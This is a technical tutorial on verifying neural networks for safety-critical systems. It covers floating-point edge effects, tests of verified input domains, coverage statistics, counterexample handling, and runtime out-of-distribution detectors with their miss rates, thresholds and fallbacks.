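### Rounding at the edge of the domain

A proof usually treats inputs as real numbers, but a deployed network receives only numbers that its floating-point format can represent. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore defines the deployed domain as the representable inputs in the stated set. It adds that which inputs this includes may also depend on how the verifier rounds the set's limits.

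Rounding can move an input across the edge of the domain. The closest single-precision number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so the pair stored for (0.1, 0) lies just outside the strip. In double precision, 0.8 − 0.7 comes out slightly above 0.1 and 0.3 − 0.2 slightly below, so a program that checks whether the difference is at most 0.1 will reject the first pair and accept the second. The engineer can avoid the problem by proving the property for differences up to 0.101 and relying on it only up to 0.1.

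Exact equalities are riskier. No single-precision number equals 0.1 exactly, so a proof over the real numbers with the precondition `(== X[0] 0.1)` covers no input that the deployed network can receive.

A tool's tolerances can also change the domain. Suppose a network computes 0.1001 − |x₁ − x₂|. Its output is positive throughout the strip, but a tool that lets inputs exceed the limit by 0.001 can return a pair that differs by 0.1005, where the output is −0.0004. Earlier competitions allowed such a tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition required the input of a counterexample to satisfy the precondition exactly.

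Widening the domain doesn't solve every floating-point problem, because the deployed network's output can differ from the exact output even when the input is well inside it. For example, the misleading networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* detect the order or precision of the deployed calculations and then misclassify most inputs. No choice of input set rules this out, so the engineer should state the number format, software and hardware as operating conditions, alongside the limits on the inputs.

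In VNN-LIB 2.0, the type `real` in the sensor query permits the verifier to use real-number arithmetic, but Roy and colleagues state that the result may then be unsound for the deployed network. The type `float32` specifies single-precision arithmetic instead.

### Testing the encoded set

The engineer first checks that the domain isn't empty by removing the output assertion and querying the verifier for any input that satisfies the remaining constraints. If the domain combines several regions with "or", each region needs its own query, because a single non-empty region makes the whole query satisfiable. The engineer should then convert the returned input to physical units and check that it is realistic, since a proof over a non-empty set can still be vacuous if the set contains only unrealistic inputs.

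The next check uses inputs already known to be inside or outside the domain. For the car, readings of −3.2, 0 and 3.2 m should be inside, and readings of −3.3 and 3.3 m should be outside. These five readings reveal every mistake in the table above. For the sensors, (0.9, 0.9) and (0.50, 0.59) should be inside, and (1, 0) and (0.50, 0.61) should be outside. Inputs close to the limits are the most useful, because a reading of 0 m would not reveal the mistake with retraining.

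These tests should use the deployed preprocessing code and the file that the verifier reads. A separate conversion written for the tests may contain the same mistake as the query.

### Measuring coverage on held-out inputs

The engineer then takes recorded inputs that played no part in defining the domain and counts how many fall outside it. Suppose that a share p of operating inputs falls outside. The probability that n independent inputs all fall inside is

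(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 3/n, this is close to e⁻³, or about 5%. So if all n inputs fall inside, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is the limit used earlier to test a single rule. With 3,000 inputs, the limit is 0.1%.

A few misses don't make the test useless, but they raise the limit.

| Held-out inputs outside the domain | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) | With n = 3,000 |
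|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 0.31% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.57% |

The limit applies to the domain under test, however the engineer constructed it, whereas the formula for fitted shapes gives an average over possible samples. As before, the inputs must be independent and come from the same conditions as operation, so n is the number of flights rather than frames. The limit is weaker for rare conditions. If 150 of the 3,000 inputs come from night-time, the limit for night-time inputs is 3/150, or 2%, even when none of them falls outside the domain.

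Reusing the data that defined the domain makes the calculation meaningless. The smallest box around 3,000 records contains all 3,000, whatever share of new inputs it misses. If the domain consisted of exactly those 3,000 points, the test would show no misses, but for continuous measurements the true miss rate would be practically 100%.

Held-out inputs can also be reused in a less obvious way, after the test. Suppose four of the 3,000 held-out inputs fall outside the domain, and the engineer widens it to include them. Counting the same inputs again gives no misses, but this doesn't support a limit of 0.1% on the miss rate, because those inputs helped define the wider domain. The old limit of 0.31% still holds, since the wider domain contains everything the old one did. To claim 0.1%, the engineer needs about 3,000 new inputs with no misses.

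Testing many domains on one held-out set causes a similar problem. A domain with a true miss rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000 inputs. If an engineer tests ten such domains and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The engineer should therefore test the chosen domain on a new set of inputs.

### Enlarging the domain slightly

Limits such as 0.05 for a sensor's error are estimates, so the engineer should check whether the proof depends on their exact values. If each sensor could be off by 0.06, real readings could differ by 0.12. The sensor network still passes on this wider strip, where f ≥ 0.38. The network that computes 0.1001 − |x₁ − x₂| passes on the original strip but fails on the wider one, so the engineer needs much better evidence for that network that the sensors are never off by more than 0.05.

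The enlargement should be in physical units. Adding 0.01 to each limit in the car's query adds 8 cm to the permitted position, but the same change in another variable could be negligible or huge. If the proof for the wider domain succeeds, it can replace the proof for the narrower one.

This check covers small errors in a known limit. It won't reveal a missing condition far from the domain, such as a stuck sensor.

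### Judging a counterexample

When the verifier returns a counterexample, the engineer should first run the deployed preprocessing and network on it. If the input violates the precondition or the output satisfies the postcondition, the cause is probably a numerical error or a mistake in the query. This check would have caught wrong counterexamples like those from Marabou's Python interface.

If the counterexample survives, the engineer converts it to physical units and asks experts whether it could occur under the stated operating conditions. If they say it could but accept the network's behaviour on it, as with ACAS Xu property 2, the engineer should revise the postcondition and leave the domain unchanged. If the experts can't decide, the safe choice is to treat the input as possible.

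The engineer can also test the experts by mixing counterexamples with unusual recorded inputs without saying which are which. Experts who call several of the recorded inputs impossible may also be wrong about the counterexamples.

If the experts agree that an input is impossible, they should give a reason that applies to more than that input. For (1, 0), the reason is the limit on each sensor's error, so the engineer adds the general rule |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 to the precondition.

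Removing only the point (1, 0) would not help, because the verifier could return (1, 0.001) next. Removing every point within 0.1 of it would still leave (0.8, 0). The engineer could keep removing points indefinitely, and the resulting domain would depend on the network's errors instead of the sensors' behaviour. Dismissing the counterexample and leaving the query unchanged is not enough either. A verifier usually stops at the first counterexample it finds, so the rest of the domain would remain unproved.

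After adding a rule, the engineer has to repeat all the checks because the rule may also exclude real inputs. Suppose someone sets the limit on the difference at 0.02 instead of 0.1. The query has no counterexamples, and the set isn't empty. But if each sensor's error is equally likely to lie anywhere within ±0.05, about 64% of real readings differ by more than 0.02, and the held-out test would reveal the mistake. The engineer can reuse the same held-out inputs if nobody used them to choose the rule, but otherwise needs new ones.

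## Using a runtime detector to decide when the guarantee applies

A proof covers only the verified domain, so the running system has to keep inputs outside that domain from reaching the network or detect them when they arrive.

### Three ways to make the precondition hold

One way to know that the guarantee applies is to prove that the upstream system can only produce inputs in the domain. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) does this for part of a robot's input. A large model interprets camera images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives safety sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the robot's action. The large model's last step is tanh, whose values always lie between −1 and 1, so the small network's precondition on those numbers holds even when the large model misreads the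 image. The verifier then only has to analyse the small network, which has two layers of 32 units. This works for those numbers because software limits them, but it doesn't extend to the sensor readings, because no proof about software can rule out a sensor sticking at 0.

An engineer can instead clip the inputs, replacing any that fall outside the domain with the nearest one inside it. If c is the clipping step, c(x) always lies in the domain, so f(c(x)) satisfies the postcondition for every x. In the two-sensor example, clipping to the strip turns the pair (1, 0) into (0.55, 0.45), and the network returns 0.4. The engineer could truthfully report a proof that covers every possible pair of readings.

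However, clipping gives the network readings that no sensor produced. If the true value is 1 and the second sensor is stuck at 0, the clipped pair suggests a value of about 0.5, and the output looks normal. Clipping can also understate a danger. The top of the ACAS Xu networks' speed range is 1,200 ft/s, so an intruder flying at 1,800 ft/s would be clipped to that speed, and the networks' advice would be for an aircraft that arrives later than the real one.

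Clipping is reasonable for rounding errors, such as a reading of 1.0000001 on a scale that ends at 1. For larger changes, the system should record the original input and raise an alarm. Otherwise the engineer loses the count of inputs that fell outside the domain, which is the most direct evidence of how well the domain covers the inputs the system receives.

The remaining option is to check each input, use the network's output if the input passes, and switch to a fallback if it fails. Corsi and colleagues also do this, using a verification tool before deployment to search for regions of the small network's input space where its actions are safe. In operation, the robot carries out any action the network chooses in those regions. Elsewhere, a "shield" tests the proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. They report no safety violations in any of their simulated environments.

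The tool they use certifies its regions statistically, so a small share ρ of the certified volume may still violate the property. They prove that the resulting violation rate is at most

ρ · d · (certified share of the input space),

where d compares how often the robot visits its most common states with how often it would if visits were spread evenly. If ρ is 0.1% and d is 10, the limit is about 1%. But in the indoor task the small network receives 11 distances and 12 numbers from the large model. These values are probably closely related, so real inputs may fill only a thin part of the 23-dimensional space. In that case d is enormous and the limit is useless.

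### How many violations get through

Let D be the verified domain and A the set of inputs that the check accepts. The property holds everywhere in D, so an accepted input can violate it only if it lies in A but outside D. Therefore

P(accepted and violating) ≤ P(in A but outside D) = p · m,

where p is the share of operating inputs outside D, and m is the share of those that the check accepts.

If the detector checks membership in D exactly, with a margin for rounding, then A lies inside D and the bound is zero. Boxes, linear rules and limits on hidden-layer values all allow such a check. However, the check is exact only for the numbers it receives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that some verified properties can't be monitored directly, and that a monitor's validity depends on how correctly the system represents physical states. For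 example, the two failed sensors that both report 0 pass the check |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1.

A statistical detector scores how unusual each input is and accepts those that score below a threshold. Engineers use one when testing whether an input belongs to D is too slow or impossible. For example, if D consists of the images a generative model can produce, each test requires a search for the right latent point. The accepted set A then differs from D, so the engineer has to either bound p · m separately or prove the property on A. The level sets of the flow from Abu Zaid and colleagues could serve as both precondition and check, but their robustness proof covered less than 1% of such a set, so a check that accepted only the proven part would have to reject nearly all of the set.

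Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, derive a similar bound for a network that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. They have no proof, so their bound also includes the failure rate from testing. Outside the intended scope, they assume that the network always fails, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything else. In their example, 5 in 10,000 uses are out of scope. Half of these occur because the car has left Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of that half. The out-of-scope term is then

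0.0005 × (1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.00025,

about an eighth of their safety target of 0.002. A proof of correct recognition throughout the intended scope would remove the testing term but leave this one.

### A budget at ten frames a second

Rates that look small can produce many events when a network runs continuously. Suppose a neural network receives ten camera frames a second and one frame in 1,000 is outside D. Suppose also that the detector accepts 10% of the frames outside D and rejects 5% of the valid ones.

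| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frames outside D | 36,000 × 0.001 | 36 an hour |
| Accepted frames outside D | 36 × 0.1 | 3.6 an hour |
| False alarms | 600 × 0.999 × 0.05 | About 30 a minute |

The network may behave well on some of the 3.6 frames, so that figure is an upper limit on accepted violations. To reduce the limit to one frame in 1,000 hours without changing p, the detector would have to accept at most one in 36,000 of the frames outside D. By the rule used earlier for held-out inputs, showing this with 95% confidence would mean testing the detector on about 108,000 independent inputs from outside D and finding that it rejects them all.

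### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest score for a classifier is its softmax confidence. If s₁, …, s_K are the network's scores for K classes, softmax converts the score for class k into

e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

These values sum to 1, and the largest is the confidence. The detector rejects inputs with low confidence.

The weakness is that a network can be most confident where it has seen no data. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) explains why this happens in ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise affine, so a straight path away from the data eventually stays in one affine region. There, the gap between the highest score and the others almost always keeps growing. If two classes score 2t and t at distance t, the confidence is 73% at t = 1 and 99.995% at t = 10. Pixels have limited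 ranges, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the data, but a corrupted sensor value can if nothing limits it.

Feature-distance scores compare an input's hidden values with those of the training data. For example, the engineer can compute the mean of the hidden values for each class and use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. Like hidden-layer boxes, this score can miss an input that is unlike the training data if the network maps it to similar hidden values.

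A density score is the probability density that a generative model assigns to an input. A detector that rejects low-density inputs can miss foreign images, because some of them receive high densities. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper concludes that the models seem to capture low-level statistics instead of what an image shows.

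An input can also have a high density without being typical. Suppose a model has 784 independent latent variables with standard normal distributions. The point where they are all zero has the highest latent density, about 10¹⁷⁰ times that of an ordinary draw, yet practically no draw lands near it. A detector that accepts every input with a higher latent density than an ordinary draw will accept this point. An upper limit on the density would exclude it, but a foreign image can have an ordinary density and pass both limits.

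The 2018 paper also shows that the house-number problem would persist for every constant-volume version of the flow Glow, whatever its parameters, if the latent density is log-concave (its logarithm never curves upwards). The flow from Abu Zaid and colleagues also has constant volume, because its Jacobian determinant is constant. Although the analysis covers a different architecture, it is a good reason to test such a flow on foreign images before using its density as a detector.

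### Choosing the threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. The engineer computes the scores of n valid inputs that played no part in building the detector and sorts them from least to most unusual. For a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A new input from the same distribution exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, by the argument used earlier for fitted shapes. With n = 999 and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. Setting an ellipsoid's radius to the largest held-out distance, as described earlier, is the special case α = 1/(n + 1).

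The calculation uses no invalid inputs, so it puts no limit on misses. A detector that ignores the input and returns a random score meets the 5% guarantee after calibration, but it also accepts 95% of invalid inputs. A report that a detector is "conformally calibrated at 95%" therefore gives an estimate of the alarm rate but no value for m.

### Why the miss rate is hard to bound

A detector's miss rate is always relative to a particular collection of invalid inputs, and the system may encounter different ones in operation. If the detector accepts any inputs outside D, its miss rate is 100% on a source that produces only those inputs.

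Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when an algorithm can learn to detect inputs from classes that were absent in training. They find a necessary condition and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. One obstacle is overlap between the inputs a detector should accept and those it should reject. If the second sensor sticks at 0 when the true value is 0.05, the pair (0.05, 0) is identical to one that two working sensors could produce, so no detector that sees only the pair can detect the fault.

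Useful detectors may still be possible despite these results. Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain positive results in several cases by replacing uniform with non-uniform learnability. Roughly, a non-uniform guarantee lets the required sample size depend on the problem, instead of requiring one size that is enough for every problem of a given kind. This makes it less useful to an engineer who must decide in advance how much data to collect for unknown conditions.

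Engineers can measure a detector's false alarms and compare detectors on test collections, but they have no absolute figure for how well a detector performs on unknown inputs. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using advanced detectors as a last line of defence but not counting them in the calculation. They do count satellite positioning, because "outside Germany" is a known condition that a sensor can measure.

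In the ten-frame budget, this policy means setting m = 1 for frames whose cause is unknown. If the cause is unknown for all 36 frames an hour, the limit rises from 3.6 to 36. For known faults, the engineer can collect examples and use a cautious estimate. Kläs and colleagues do this for a monitor of in-scope failures. The monitor detects 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but they assume it detects only 30%, the lower bound at 99.99% confidence.

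### Certified detectors

Some detectors have provable guarantees of their own. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduces GOOD, a training method that uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on a classifier's confidence throughout a small ball around an out-of-distribution image, and trains the classifier to keep that bound low. When the bound is low, no change within the ball can make the classifier confident about the image, but the training reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

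Meinke and colleagues avoid most of that loss by using two networks. An ordinary classifier gives the probability of each class, and a small discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that the image is in-distribution. Their system, ProoD, combines them as

P(class y) = q(x) · (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

When q(x) is small, every class gets a probability close to 1/K. The confidence is at most 1/K + q(x)(K − 1)/K, so bounding it only requires a proof about the discriminator. With ten classes, if interval arithmetic shows that q stays below 0.1 throughout a ball, the confidence stays below 19% there. The discriminator's output weights are negative, which makes q fall towards zero far from the data and, under a mild condition, removes the overconfidence described above.

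On CIFAR-10, ProoD classified 94.99% of test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary classifier and 87.39% for one of the GOOD models. The table gives the probability that a random valid image gets higher confidence than a random foreign one. In the last column, an attacker may change each pixel of the foreign image by up to 0.01, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Valid images | Foreign images | Unaltered | Guaranteed under attack |
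|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Nine types of animal | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| Nine types of animal | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% |

A detector without a certificate has a guaranteed value of 0%, so even 19.7% is an advance. But these figures average over all thresholds, whereas the inequality requires the share of foreign inputs accepted at one threshold. Meinke and colleagues state that no method at the time, including theirs, could give a useful bound on that share under attack. Their guarantees also hold only around the foreign images they tested, so unknown inputs remain a problem.

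### Proofs that include the detector

A different kind of proof establishes which inputs a detector accepts. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) applies PREMAP2 to the small detector on which Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP. The detector has two inputs and layers of 200, 200 and 3 neurons. In 2.9 seconds on a CPU, PREMAP2 computed a region that contains the accepted set and has 1.1 times its volume. INVPROP took 12 seconds on a GPU to compute a slightly looser region. PREMAP2 also took 6.9 seconds to compute a region inside the accepted set with 0.9 times its volume.

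The outer approximation contains every input the detector accepts. If it lies inside D, so does the accepted set, and the bound on accepted violations is zero without an estimate of m. This approach is practical with two input dimensions but not for images, which have thousands.

The engineer can also give the acceptance rule to the verifier as part of the precondition. Suppose that a detector accepts class y only if its softmax confidence is at least τ. The score for y must then exceed every other score by at least

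ln(τ / (1 − τ)),

or 2.94 for τ = 95%. These linear constraints on the outputs also admit some inputs that the detector rejects, so a proof over them covers everything it accepts. If the verifier returns an image of noise that the detector accepts, the engineer has found an input that would get past the detector if it ever arrived.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes doing the proof itself while the system runs. A certificate is a function of the system's state that guarantees a property as long as the function meets certain conditions. A runtime monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach from its current one and checks the conditions there, so it doesn't need a fixed domain that covers all of operation. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations of the conditions with little extra computation.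 The system still needs a safe fallback for when a check fails.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

Dario and colleagues measured what monitors achieve on the runway detector described earlier. They used three:

- A position monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie inside the landing cone.
- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values.
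- A network monitor draws boxes around values near the network's output that led to correct detections, and rejects values outside them.

The table gives the results for 2,212 test images. The last column follows from the others.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
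| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and network | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they reject about half of the errors. But they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would remove about 41% of the errors. The network is wrong on 17.7% of accepted images, hardly better than the 20.2% without monitors. The researchers consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

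The image monitor seems much better than the network monitor on degraded images. Under strong noise, it caught every error, while the network monitor caught only about 6%. But under medium defocus blur, the image monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted-glass blur, it did worse than chance, rejecting 16% of the images the network got wrong and 22% of those it got right.

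These figures treat rejecting an image that the network handles correctly as a drawback. But if the guarantee excludes blurred images, the monitor should reject them, even when the network would have found the runway. Whether the image monitor did well therefore depends on its purpose.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should detect inputs that the network gets wrong. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute because of the mismatches described earlier between the in-distribution set and the model scope. It is also hard to define which inputs are unfamiliar. When the researchers doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs, the network still classified 80% correctly, and there is no obvious brightness at which an image becomes out-of-distribution.

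Researchers tested how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch. They simulated the detector by using the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every in-distribution one. Even when the OOD images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. It missed more when the OOD images were degraded or adversarial.

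The result could be much worse in operation, because the percentage of errors caught depends on how many images come from unknown classes. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images, as one of theirs did on CIFAR-10, and every image from an unknown class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 ordinary images and only ten from unknown classes, it catches 10 of 640, or less than 2%.

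Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in 54 settings and found that their ranking depended on the goal. The hidden-layer boxes from *Outside the Box* caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at detecting foreign images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise judges monitors by the errors they reject. *Prophecy* checks new inputs against rules about neuron activity to predict whether the output is correct. For robots and vehicles, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the safety property directly, since an unfamiliar input need not lead to a violation. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting its calibration as new data arrive.

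The strength of the objection depends on what the engineer has proved. If the postcondition is that the output is correct, the network makes no errors in D, and the monitor only has to check whether an input is in D. Familiarity is still the wrong test, because a detector trained on the winter log would reject the warm-day pair (0.9, 0.9), which lies in the strip and is covered by the proof.

If the postcondition is weaker than full correctness, the network can still make errors inside D. For example, the proof that the Audi network never steers far left on a right bend doesn't rule out driving straight on, and even a perfect check of D would accept the images in D that cause this error. The engineer then also needs an error monitor, with its own test results.

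However, an error monitor can't replace the check of D. It may accept an input outside D because the network will probably be right, but the proof doesn't cover that input. The system should log these inputs separately so that nobody counts them as verified.

The term "out-of-model-scope" can also cause confusion because papers define it differently. Guérin and colleagues use it for inputs that the network gets wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for inputs whose internal representation lacks the features on which the network's prediction normally relies. The paper proposes testing for these features because EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the network's representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. The network can get an image wrong even when the features are present, so an image that passes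 this test can still be out-of-model-scope by Guérin and colleagues' definition.

### Runs of related frames

The averages in the ten-frame budget hold even if neighbouring frames are related, but invalid frames can then arrive together. The 36 invalid frames an hour could all come from one 3.6-second burst of glare. If the detector misses one burst in ten completely, it still accepts an average of 3.6 invalid frames an hour, but they arrive as 3.6 seconds of continuous invalid input once every ten hours. This is much more dangerous than an occasional bad frame that later processing can smooth out.

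Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after three rejected frames in a row. If false rejections are independent, three occur in a row at 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of frames, which reduces 30 alarms a minute to about 4.5 an hour. If they come in long runs, perhaps because one runway has unusual markings, the rule barely helps. It also delays every justified alarm by 0.2 seconds, and the frames used during that delay count as accepted.

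Dario and colleagues treated each image independently, so their results don't show how alarms would cluster during a landing. To find out, an engineer has to replay whole flights and record the length of each run of misses or alarms.

### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting an input helps only if the fallback is safe. Let a be the share of frames that the detector rejects, and r the probability that the fallback violates the requirement on a rejected frame. The bound for the whole system is then

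P(violation) ≤ p · m + a · r.

False alarms can make a system less safe as well as less available. In the budget, the detector rejects about 1,830 frames an hour, nearly all of them valid. If the fallback fails on one rejected frame in 1,000, it adds about 1.8 violations an hour to the 3.6 that the detector may let through.

Kläs and colleagues list several fallbacks, including switching to a simpler algorithm with stronger safety evidence, slowing down, handing control to a driver and performing a manoeuvre that minimises risk. The engineer has to test the chosen fallback in the conditions that trigger it, because those conditions may affect it too. For example, fog that hides the runway from the camera also hides it from the pilot. Handing over control also becomes unreliable if the detector raises too many false alarms, because a driver who gets 30 a minute will soon ignore them.

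The fallback also needs enough time. The landing cone ends 148 m from the runway. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers that distance in about two seconds, which is very little time for a pilot to notice an alarm, take over and climb away. The engineer could end the network's domain further out, so that a rejection always leaves time to abandon the landing.
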